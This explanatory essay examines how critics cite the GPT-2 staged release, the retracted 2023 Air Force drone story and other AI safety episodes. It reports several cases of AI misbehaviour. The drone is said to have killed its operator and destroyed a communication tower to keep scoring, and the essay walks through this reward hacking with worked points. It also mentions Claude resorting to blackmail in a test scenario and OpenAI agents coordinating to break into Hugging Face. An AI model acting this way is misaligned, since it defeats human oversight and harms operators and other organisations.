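# How skeptics and accelerationists cite debunked AI safety stories

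## Who cites these stories, and what "debunked" can mean

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it would withhold its newest model from the public because it was too good at finding security flaws in other people's software. Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, replied on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts, that OpenAI had given the same warning about a model called GPT-2 in 2019 and that nothing had come of it. He called the new warning "mostly theater", according to the machine transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). The episode notes (All-In, 2026) billed the segment with the question "serious or marketing stunt?"

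People who doubt a new warning about AI often point to an earlier one that its source withdrew, or that events did not bear out, and conclude that the new one deserves little belief. Some conclude the same about the whole study of AI risk. Besides GPT-2, their examples include a 2023 story about a military drone that turned on its operator and a 2025 experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Palihapitiya's version matters more than most because of who listens to him. Axios (2026), admittedly while introducing its own interview with him, said his opinions carry weight in the White House and with hundreds of thousands of podcast listeners.

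GPT-2 and Claude are both language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They write by making that prediction repeatedly, a fragment at a time. Training produces a large set of numbers, and the finished model works from those numbers without going back to the text. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a 2023 essay in New Lines Magazine, describes a chatbot as scanning a vast dataset of old writing for patterns, which is a common but slightly inaccurate description. Developers have since connected such models to other software, so recent models can run programs and carry out long tasks on a computer. This is partly why the warnings have moved from spam and fake news, the worry in 2019, to computer break-ins.

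AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause harm, and how to prevent it. Harm may come from accidents, misuse, or a system pursuing something its makers did not intend. Much of the work is close to ordinary engineering, such as testing a model before release, monitoring it afterwards, and making it harder to abuse. Some of it concerns existential risk, the possibility of AI wiping out humanity or permanently taking control from it.

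A company can have practical and legal reasons to warn the public about its own product, though such warnings look odd and prompt much of the suspicion. Anthropic gave its April model to about forty large organisations first so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. A company that offers shares to the public also has to disclose what might go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus names "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are...*. Lawyers have every reason to make such lists long, so the entry is weak evidence of either sincere dread or salesmanship.

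Critics also question whether people who warn about AI believe their own warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers soon asked whether the executives wanted publicity. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects earlier suspicions of this kind, most of them aimed at Elon Musk, whose critics said he raised alarms to boost sales or to win the technical race. The survey answers that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. That is weaker evidence than the survey suggests, because it shows that his worry came first but not why he made his later warnings.

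### The people who cite them

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Their online movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", takes part of its name from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that made AI risk one of its chief causes. Accelerationists see a warning that came to nothing as evidence of wasted time. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes an opponent of safety proposals with a similar view, who called them "a non-solution to a non-problem" and accused their supporters of Luddism.

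Investors and officials who oppose regulation often sound like accelerationists, though their case usually rests on markets and competition. They disagree about particular warnings. Brad Gerstner, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, sat at the same table as Palihapitiya in April and praised Anthropic for holding its model back. He liked that the company had acted without the government telling it to, which he took as proof that the industry could look after itself. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers depend on, has said that the labs would have to shut if their models proved unsafe, and that their legal liability would be enormous. He still called the fears a distraction and no reason to regulate, Tom's Hardware reported.

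This group most readily alleges regulatory capture, in which rules intended to restrain an industry end up benefiting its established companies. In a June 2026 episode summarised by Asianet Newsable's *'SPAC King' Chamath Palihapitiya Says Frontier AI Labs Created...*, Palihapitiya argued that fear of AI would lead governments to demand identity checks, monitoring and audit trails. He argued that only a handful of firms could provide these at scale, so smaller competitors would drop out, and he expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to win. By September, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026), he said that a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down would concentrate power in Anthropic. These claims could both be true, but he named different beneficiaries three months apart, and anyone alleging capture needs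 to specify which rule would favour which company.

Hype critics think AI companies exaggerate the power of their systems, partly by warning about it. Many of these critics want more regulation. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses the companies of presenting self-promotion as self-criticism, and worries that grand talk of extinction hides everyday injuries such as copyright theft. The piece appears on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harms of AI. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender argues that reporters treat industry insiders as the experts, listening wide-eyed to both the enthusiastic and the terrified, and label everyone else a sceptic. The magazine adds that these two kinds of insider have more in common than they seem to, because both proclaim how awesome the technology is.

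Other researchers object more narrowly to the evidence for what the systems can do. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. For an empirical claim, rigorous support means a reproducible study whose result holds outside the original experiment and is not overstated. A high score on a multiple-choice test, for instance, does not by itself show that a model understands language. Some of her examples are dated because they concern models from 2023 and earlier, but the standard still applies. Under this definition, a frightening claim backed by a careful experiment is not hype, even if it gets a lot of press coverage.

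The journalist Casey Newton divided these people into outsiders, who in his view believe that AI is "fake and sucks", and insiders, who understand that it is "real and dangerous". Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, objected that most of the sceptics Newton had in mind believe both. They think a chatbot that is often wrong does damage because it is often wrong. Stiefel seems right, and this explains why people can cite the same story for opposite policies. An accelerationist cites GPT-2 to argue that governments should leave AI alone, while a hype critic may cite it to argue that governments should regulate what the products do to people now and stop relying on the industry's claims about what they might do later.

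Most of this argument takes place in podcasts, posts and opinion columns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that systematically made the case against existential risk, although the press covered that case at length. The people who cite the old stories are therefore mostly speaking informally, and they rarely say which part of a story they think is false.

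### Criti-hype

The hype critics' favourite word, "criti-hype", comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the United States, traces the word to his 2021 essay and defines it as criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks. The essay criticised his fellow critics and was titled *You're Doing It Wrong*, as Vice noted when it interviewed him.

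*Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, by Cory Doctorow on Pluralistic, is a clear example. Barack Obama had blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Doctorow replied that anyone who says technology companies can brainwash people with machine learning is repeating the companies' own sales pitch. The term "criti-hype" soon reached AI researchers. LeCun (2023), one of the best-known computer scientists to doubt that today's models threaten humanity, recommended Vinsel's essay for giving a name to work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology.

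*To Be, Or Not To Be?* argues that criti-hype produces bad rules, and gives the example of software that claims to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a power the software may not have. Campaigners then drew attention back to the harm it was already doing in areas such as hiring and criminal investigations, where a system can hurt people even if it doesn't work. In a 2024 piece summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel gives scholars similar advice, complaining that they chase the latest fashionable technology when they could start from injuries people already suffer.

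The meaning of "criti-hype" has shifted. Vinsel used it for outsiders who believed too much of what companies told them, but Jones applies it to the companies themselves, defining it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. In its broad sense, the word now covers any criticism or warning that advertises a technology by accepting inflated claims about its power. To show that an outsider's criticism or warning is criti-hype, a critic needs evidence that the claims were inflated. Jones's accusation also requires evidence about the company's motive, which is much harder to find.

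Proving the motive would not settle whether the warning was true. David Sacks, another co-host of the podcast, whom Donald Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, said in April that Anthropic had a record of marketing its products through fear. He then said he thought this warning was legitimate, because a model that gets better at writing code should also get better at finding security holes in it. Sacks is a critic of Anthropic, so his concession carries some weight.

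### Five uses of one word

To debunk a claim is to show that it is false. In arguments about AI, people use the word, or others to the same effect, for five different situations:

- The event never happened. A US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which a drone killed its operator, and later said that nobody had run it.
- A precaution looks excessive in hindsight. OpenAI spent most of 2019 releasing GPT-2 in stages, for fear of a flood of spam and disinformation that the model did not bring.
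- An experiment took place, but people retell it without its conditions. Claude did resort to blackmail in 2025, in a scenario that Anthropic's researchers had invented to see what it would do.
- The warning is still open. When Palihapitiya dismissed Anthropic's claims in April 2026, the organisations with early access had barely started looking for flaws.
- People doubted a report and later evidence supported it. Critics were suspicious of the first accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, in July 2026, and investigators then confirmed that OpenAI's agents had done it.

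Only the drone story is debunked in the ordinary sense. It is a walked-back story, meaning that its source or publisher later retracted, corrected or substantially softened it. The GPT-2 story is at most a false alarm, a warning whose predicted harm did not appear within the stated time and conditions. A false alarm differs from a false report because the person who raises it may describe a system accurately but misjudge what people will do with it.

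The blackmail experiment shows how easy it is to confuse these categories. According to StationLM's transcript, Sacks called it embarrassing "to the level of being a hoax". But Anthropic did run the experiment, and Claude did produce the behaviour. Sacks is objecting to an inference when he disputes how the researchers got that result and whether it is evidence about ordinary use.

Warnings that are still open cause even more confusion. Jones lists the industry's alarms, from five years ago to "yesterday", and says none has come true. One of his targets is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at about one in ten. Nothing in the next few weeks could have refuted that, and even humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute it, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction means it probably will not happen. The 2023 statement on extinction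 gave no date. Jones makes a better point when he complains that such forecasts come without evidence or any account of how extinction would happen. That makes them unsupported, and perhaps not worth acting on, but nobody has debunked them.

The Hugging Face case rarely appears in lists of failed warnings because the report held up. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another coordinated and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face contacted it. Any estimate of how often alarming reports about AI turn out wrong has to count cases like this one as well as GPT-2, but people collecting examples of hype have no reason to look for them.

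Two questions about these stories remain. The first is whether a retraction in 2023 or an overcautious release in 2019 is a reason to doubt a warning from different people about a different system. The second is whether the stories have changed what the public or policymakers think about AI risk as a whole.

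## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model that could continue a user's sentence or two for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its predecessor, GPT, had less than a tenth as many. OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-2's weaknesses. The model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects that people write about constantly, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

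AI researchers in 2019 usually published a trained model along with the paper about it, so that anyone could run the model. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), and abusive or faked social media posts. OpenAI wrote that its results, together with recent progress in synthetic images, audio and video, implied that technology was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper to produce.

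OpenAI stated its forecast without qualification but was less certain about withholding the model. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish findings that others could misuse, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to do the same. It acknowledged that other groups could rebuild and publish the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give everyone else more time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not promise to release anything larger.

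Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among the post's seven authors, so critics who drew a comparison with GPT-2 in 2026 were talking about some of the same people. Some of those who worried about misuse had also pushed to build the model. Amodei said in a 2019 interview that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, and he and other safety researchers had trained larger and larger models to get there.

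### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Independent used it the next day in the headline of Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). Wired's headline had "Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, a short notice for programmers, attributed to Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements. Other headlines stayed closer to the facts. KSL's *This AI is so good at writing*, which included remarks Clark made to CNN Business, said in its headline only that the creators wouldn't let readers use it.

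Some of what Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told reporters was scarier than the post, and some was milder. He told MIT Technology Review, in *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), that the team had quickly found it easy to get malicious-looking text out of the model. But he also said that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he estimated would take "one or two years". He told The Verge that GPT-2 was comparable to the face-swapping programs behind deepfakes, which people had used to make pornography of others without their consent, according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of The Verge's report. On the day of the announcement, then, Clark thought that something like GPT-2 might soon be able to run a propaganda campaign, but he was not claiming that GPT-2 already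 could.

OpenAI deserves part of the blame for the headlines. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, a scathing account from 2019, describes how OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo. About half of the email was about GPT-2, and the other half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not rule it out, and that they were more concerned about text generators as a class. Journalists could easily miss both points in an email like that, and a reader who learns that a laboratory has withheld a model over "malicious applications" will reasonably conclude that the model is dangerous.

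The phrase "too dangerous to release" is a paraphrase that leaves out OpenAI's doubt. OpenAI had said it was unsure and wanted time to find out, so releasing GPT-2 nine months later was one of the two expected outcomes. The release would have amounted to a retraction if OpenAI had declared the model too dangerous. Even so, the version without the doubt had become the common one by November. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, which passed on another report from The Verge, attributed the judgement to OpenAI in the headline.

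### The argument among researchers

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) described the general reaction as amazement and concern in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Academics who worked on language processing were mostly hostile. They said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get publicity.

Some of the hostility came from people who doubted that GPT-2 would make fake news worse. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily write fake news without AI. Yann LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human being could also spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether we should stop making babies. His serious point was that disinformation is not limited by a shortage of writers.

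The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake news had never needed to be convincing or even consistent. It only had to repeat roughly what its headline said, and a flawed generator could do that. This is a good answer, but it also supports the case for release, because if fake news can be that crude, older and worse tools could produce it too, and withholding the better tool protects people less.

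Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) laid out the theory that OpenAI knew reporters liked stories about dangerous AI and withheld the model to get coverage that would raise its profile and make its safety work look more valuable. As evidence, KDnuggets noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

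These facts show that OpenAI wanted coverage, as most laboratories do, but not that its concern was insincere. The Next Web considered the embargoed email ordinary. Gardner's complaint is stronger as a criticism of method, because a laboratory unsure whether its model was dangerous had good reason to show it to outside experts before the press.

Many researchers also objected to losing access. The Gradient's open letter, *OpenAI*, asked the laboratory to release the whole model. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, called the approach counterproductive in a discussion summarised in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. OpenAI later shared the larger versions with selected partners, and Lawfare credited this with reducing the familiar tendency of closed publication to favour big institutions over small ones.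 It can't have helped much, because by November OpenAI had four research partners and had negotiated at length with each over the legal terms.

The critics had a stronger case when they said that others could rebuild the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's long report on the episode, adds that students had also replicated the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, meant to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group connected with Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

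OpenAI's staff defended the decision partly as caution under uncertainty. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, both research scientists there, said they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones. Brundage also called a full release "irreversible", according to The Lowdown Blog. A laboratory can release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Without an estimate of the risk, this is a decent argument for a short delay, but it cannot justify withholding a model forever, since it would apply to every model anyone built.

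The other argument for the staged release was that if models were going to become dangerous at some point, researchers would need habits and rules for handling them, and they could try these out at little risk on a model that probably was not dangerous. Axios knew of no earlier case in which a major research group had kept AI work secret for safety reasons. In a response shared by Changelog, Ryan Lowe of McGill University wrote that the field badly needed to start discussing its standards for ethical release.

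The release had some success as practice. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their fake-news generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But the exercise had a drawback that its defenders seem to have underrated. Most newspaper readers saw only an alarm, although specialists could tell from the post that the release was an experiment.

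*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* observes that people on both sides borrowed heavily from computer security. Howard's title also borrows the term "zero-day", which means a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to repair it. The comparison is limited because publishing a software flaw can make people safer by leading the manufacturer to fix it, but nobody can send out a fix for people's tendency to believe what they read.

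### The four releases

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the February post. It defined the term as publishing a family of models gradually, so that people have time to assess each one before the next comes out. The smallest version, public since February, became the first stage.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | Share of the full model's size |
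|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table follows its later figures.)

In May OpenAI had little new evidence about harm. It judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but much less than the full model. It also thought many others could already build something similar. It published about 250,000 text samples from each version so that researchers could work on detecting machine-written text.

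OpenAI's August release of the 774-million-parameter version came with evidence about how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had shown people news stories by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign presumably would, so the result applies to GPT-2 with human help. OpenAI said findings like these made it more cautious.

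Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without hand-picking the stories. A script generated them and filtered out obviously bad ones, and readers scored the rest for clarity, accuracy and believability. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. In its November announcement, OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

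In August, OpenAI cited the credibility of GPT-2's text as a reason for caution, but it later used the same line of research to justify the final release. Despite the apparent reversal, the two positions are consistent if one separates the total risk from the risk that the final release would add. But this reasoning also implies that OpenAI had already introduced most of the risk in August, when it published a model whose text readers found nearly as believable.

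OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted the possible culprits by skill, from curious amateurs through competent programmers to well-funded groups such as those working for governments. Among the amateurs and programmers, they found some discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written the code to misuse the model. Most of the people discussing misuse didn't understand the technology. The researchers believed that press coverage had caused the interest, which had fallen off by mid-May. If they were right, much of the interest they recorded came from publicity about the danger of misuse.

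The report concludes that threats from these less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". This was the closest OpenAI came in 2019 to saying that it had overestimated the danger. It could not offer the same reassurance about governments and organised criminals because it could not see what they did, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Critics who quote the summary in the November announcement, "no strong evidence of misuse so far", seldom mention how limited OpenAI's monitoring was.

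Researchers did show that someone could misuse the model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced propaganda that kept fairly consistently to each ideology.

Detection also gave OpenAI limited reassurance. A simple program could tell the smallest model's output from human text 88% of the time, but the full model's only 74% of the time. A better detector, which OpenAI published in November, reached about 95%. But people write nearly everything a website has to check, so false alarms could still outnumber correct flags. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both human and machine text. Out of a million posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500,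 so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

GROVER's creators argued that publishing large generators would help defenders, because the largest version of GROVER could spot its own output with 92% accuracy. OpenAI replied that publication also helps attackers. OpenAI's own best detector was built on a model that cannot generate text, which weakens the case that defenders needed the generator.

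By November, other groups had published language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its timetable anyway to give the field an example of a completed staged release. For at least the last few weeks, then, it was withholding the model more to set an example than to prevent harm.

### Whether the precaution was a mistake

No flood of spam or propaganda visibly followed the full release, and critics usually end their account there. That absence alone doesn't show why. GPT-2 may never have been much use to anyone malicious, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone undetected.

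The critics were very probably right that releasing everything in February 2019 would have done little harm. The 774-million-parameter version was public from August, and outsiders published a model similar to the full one before OpenAI did. Anyone who wanted to misuse a text generator could therefore have had one nearly as good before November, yet OpenAI's monitoring found nobody doing so. A delay is also supposed to give people time to develop defences, but detection was still unreliable after nine months.

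It doesn't follow that OpenAI decided badly. Waiting is reasonable when the expected harm from serious misuse, judged by what people know at the time, is greater than the harm from the delay. In February 2019 hardly anyone had measured how believable ordinary readers found such text. To show that the decision was unreasonable, a critic would need to argue that OpenAI could already have known the risk was negligible, or that nine months without the full model set researchers back more than the risk justified. Socher and LeCun made roughly the first argument. Most people who cite the episode now make neither argument and rely on the outcome.

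In August, OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. If spammers had adopted that version in the autumn, the precaution would have looked wise and OpenAI would presumably have withheld the full model. They didn't, and OpenAI released it. A warning that comes with a test and a promise to act on the result is better than most, although OpenAI added the test six months late.

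The broader forecast, that fake text would get cheaper, has held up much better. Clark (2019) repeated it to a committee of Congress in June 2019, saying in *Written testimony of Jack Clark* that cloud computing and machine learning were making fake media of every kind cheaper and easier to produce. Solaiman and colleagues were more specific in November. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages in bulk, but they expected somebody to eventually offer the public an easy way to generate text at scale. They called this a substantial threat because it would put the ability in unskilled hands, and said they could not predict when it would come.

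OpenAI soon gave developers access to GPT-3, GPT-2's far larger successor, through an online platform, and later released ChatGPT to the public. GPT-2 had often drifted into nonsense after a few paragraphs, but fluent text on any subject now costs next to nothing to produce.

Socher's objection still holds in one respect, because cheaper text does not necessarily mean that more people are deceived. A campaign also has to reach people and persuade them. Measuring the damage cheap text has done would require evidence about actual campaigns, and GPT-2's quiet release provides almost none. Anyone who cites GPT-2 as a failed prediction should therefore specify which prediction failed. The fear that this particular model would help swamp the internet was not borne out, but the expectation that machines would soon write plausible fakes for almost no money was correct.

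### Retellings from 2020 to 2025

After GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020) repeated the old story about GPT-2. It said that OpenAI had originally called GPT-2 too dangerous to share because of its potential to spread disinformation, and that terrified journalists had then warned of robot apocalypses, which generated "a lot of helpful hype". But the year before, the same outlet had quoted OpenAI's admission of uncertainty and explained that OpenAI had *not* claimed to know that the model was dangerous. The apocalypse is an embellishment too, because the warnings in OpenAI's post and in MIT Technology Review were about fake news, bogus posts and spam. The part about hype is fairer. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* also blamed OpenAI's caution for setting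 off overblown coverage that fed the Frankenstein story people like to tell about AI.

The retelling most useful to critics came from OpenAI itself. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do intellectual work about as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress, which would let it learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching how people use it. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

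Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said that none of the caution was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and that many security experts thanked OpenAI at the time.

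Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 mostly support his account. OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. But it also called the decision an experiment, and by November it was presenting the whole process as a test case for developers of future models, so the 2025 post is right that the release was partly a rehearsal. Brundage's phrase "100% consistent" also slightly overstates the case, because in February OpenAI made no commitment to any later release, and the schedule of stages was developed afterwards.

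Brundage's larger complaint was that the post puts the burden of proof on people who raise concerns. He thought it made concerns look alarmist unless somebody could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and left the company free to keep shipping until then. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. The post is less one-sided than he suggests. OpenAI also says in it that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and lists phishing, scams and personalised propaganda among the misuses to guard against, which are similar to the dangers it named in 2019. But Brundage was right that the passage on GPT-2 doesn't indicate that the concern had ever been reasonable.

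Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of AI hype, attacked the same post on different grounds. He told Nolan that it felt like marketing, "a way to hype AGI", and an excuse to put products into the world without proper testing. Critics had accused OpenAI of creating hype in 2019, when it held a model back, and Marcus made the same accusation in 2025, when it explained why it would hold back less. Both accusations could be right, but each needs its own evidence because the behaviour they criticize is opposite.

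Even careful journalism was imprecise about the details by then. In her summary, Nolan writes that OpenAI withheld GPT-2, gave selected news outlets a demonstration instead, and "eventually" released a partial version, but OpenAI released the small version on the day of the announcement. She also reads the 2025 post as conceding that the old concerns had proved overblown and unnecessary. In the post, OpenAI says only that the caution was large for the system's apparent power, without saying whether it was needless.

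## The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator in a simulation

The drone test described in the 2023 story never took place, and the officer who told the story admitted this the day after the first headlines. The GPT-2 dispute was different because OpenAI had built the model, and its critics argued over how dangerous it was.

The officer was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on a system that keeps F-16 fighters from crashing into the ground, and was testing F-16s that could fly themselves. He was one of nearly 70 speakers at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air and space combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. An early news report, reposted by Reader Supported News as *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator*, dates his talk to 24 May.

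Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, then published *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long account of the conference that was mostly about Ukraine, procurement and new fighters. Near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", they gave a few paragraphs to Hamilton. (Skynet is the military computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films.) They wrote that he had described a "simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike.

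The drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator told it to leave one alone, it lost the chance to score, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Robinson and Bridgewater quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". Hamilton concluded that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics.

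### The reports and the correction

The story reached the general press on Thursday 1 June. The first version of the Guardian's article (2023) opened by describing "a virtual test staged by the US military" and attributed the account to an official. Simon Willison, a well-known software developer, posted the key passage on his blog the same day and later added a note saying that the test had turned out to be a thought experiment (Willison, 2023).

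The changes are easiest to follow at Vice, because its editors logged them. Slashdot's repost preserves the first headline and opening sentence, and Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* lists the later changes at the end.

| Time | What Vice published or changed |
|---|---|
| 1 June, first version | The headline said that the drone "Kills Human Operator". The opening sentence said that the Air Force had conducted the simulated test. |
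| 1 June, 8:37 pm | Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and "killed", and added details to emphasise that no real person had died. |
| 2 June, 12:55 am | Vice changed the headline and text because the Air Force had denied running the simulation. |
| 2 June, 7:30 am | Vice changed both again to report that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the test was only a thought experiment. |

The first of these corrections made clear only that nobody had died. For another four hours, Vice still told its readers that the Air Force had run the test.

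Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied the story, telling Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that Hamilton's comments had been taken out of context and were "meant to be anecdotal", although an anecdote is usually a story about something that happened. Defense One repeated the word in its headline, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023).

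On 2 June the society added a notice to its article, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment "from outside the military". He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, whether real or simulated. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could find no further details about the thought experiment's origin.

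Full Fact published its check on 2 June, and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated the claim False on 5 June. Full Fact was more careful. It said that it could not verify exactly which simulations the Air Force or its partners might have run, but that there was no evidence for the incident now that its source had backtracked. The Air Force has a reputation to protect, but nobody has produced a document, a witness or a recording of the supposed test to contradict its denial.

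### Why people believed it

Hamilton's story matched a problem that AI researchers already knew well. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Because the score is its only information about what its makers wanted, the program can learn to score well by doing something they didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking.

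Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gave a harmless example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...* (2023). A program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game just before the last block fell, so it never lost.

The same logic would apply to the drone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 70 points, while one that kills the operator first scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second score to 50, so obeying scores higher again. But destroying the tower also stops the orders and carries no penalty, so a drone that does this scores 100. The trainers have penalised one way of stopping the orders, but the drone still misses out on points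 by obeying them. They could have removed the incentive to stop the orders by giving points only for strikes the operator had approved.

Vice compared the story to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003. In it, a very powerful AI whose only instruction is to make paperclips gathers ever more resources and removes anyone who gets in its way. Tom's Hardware made the same comparison in the subheading of *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator*: "The paperclip optimization problem ..."

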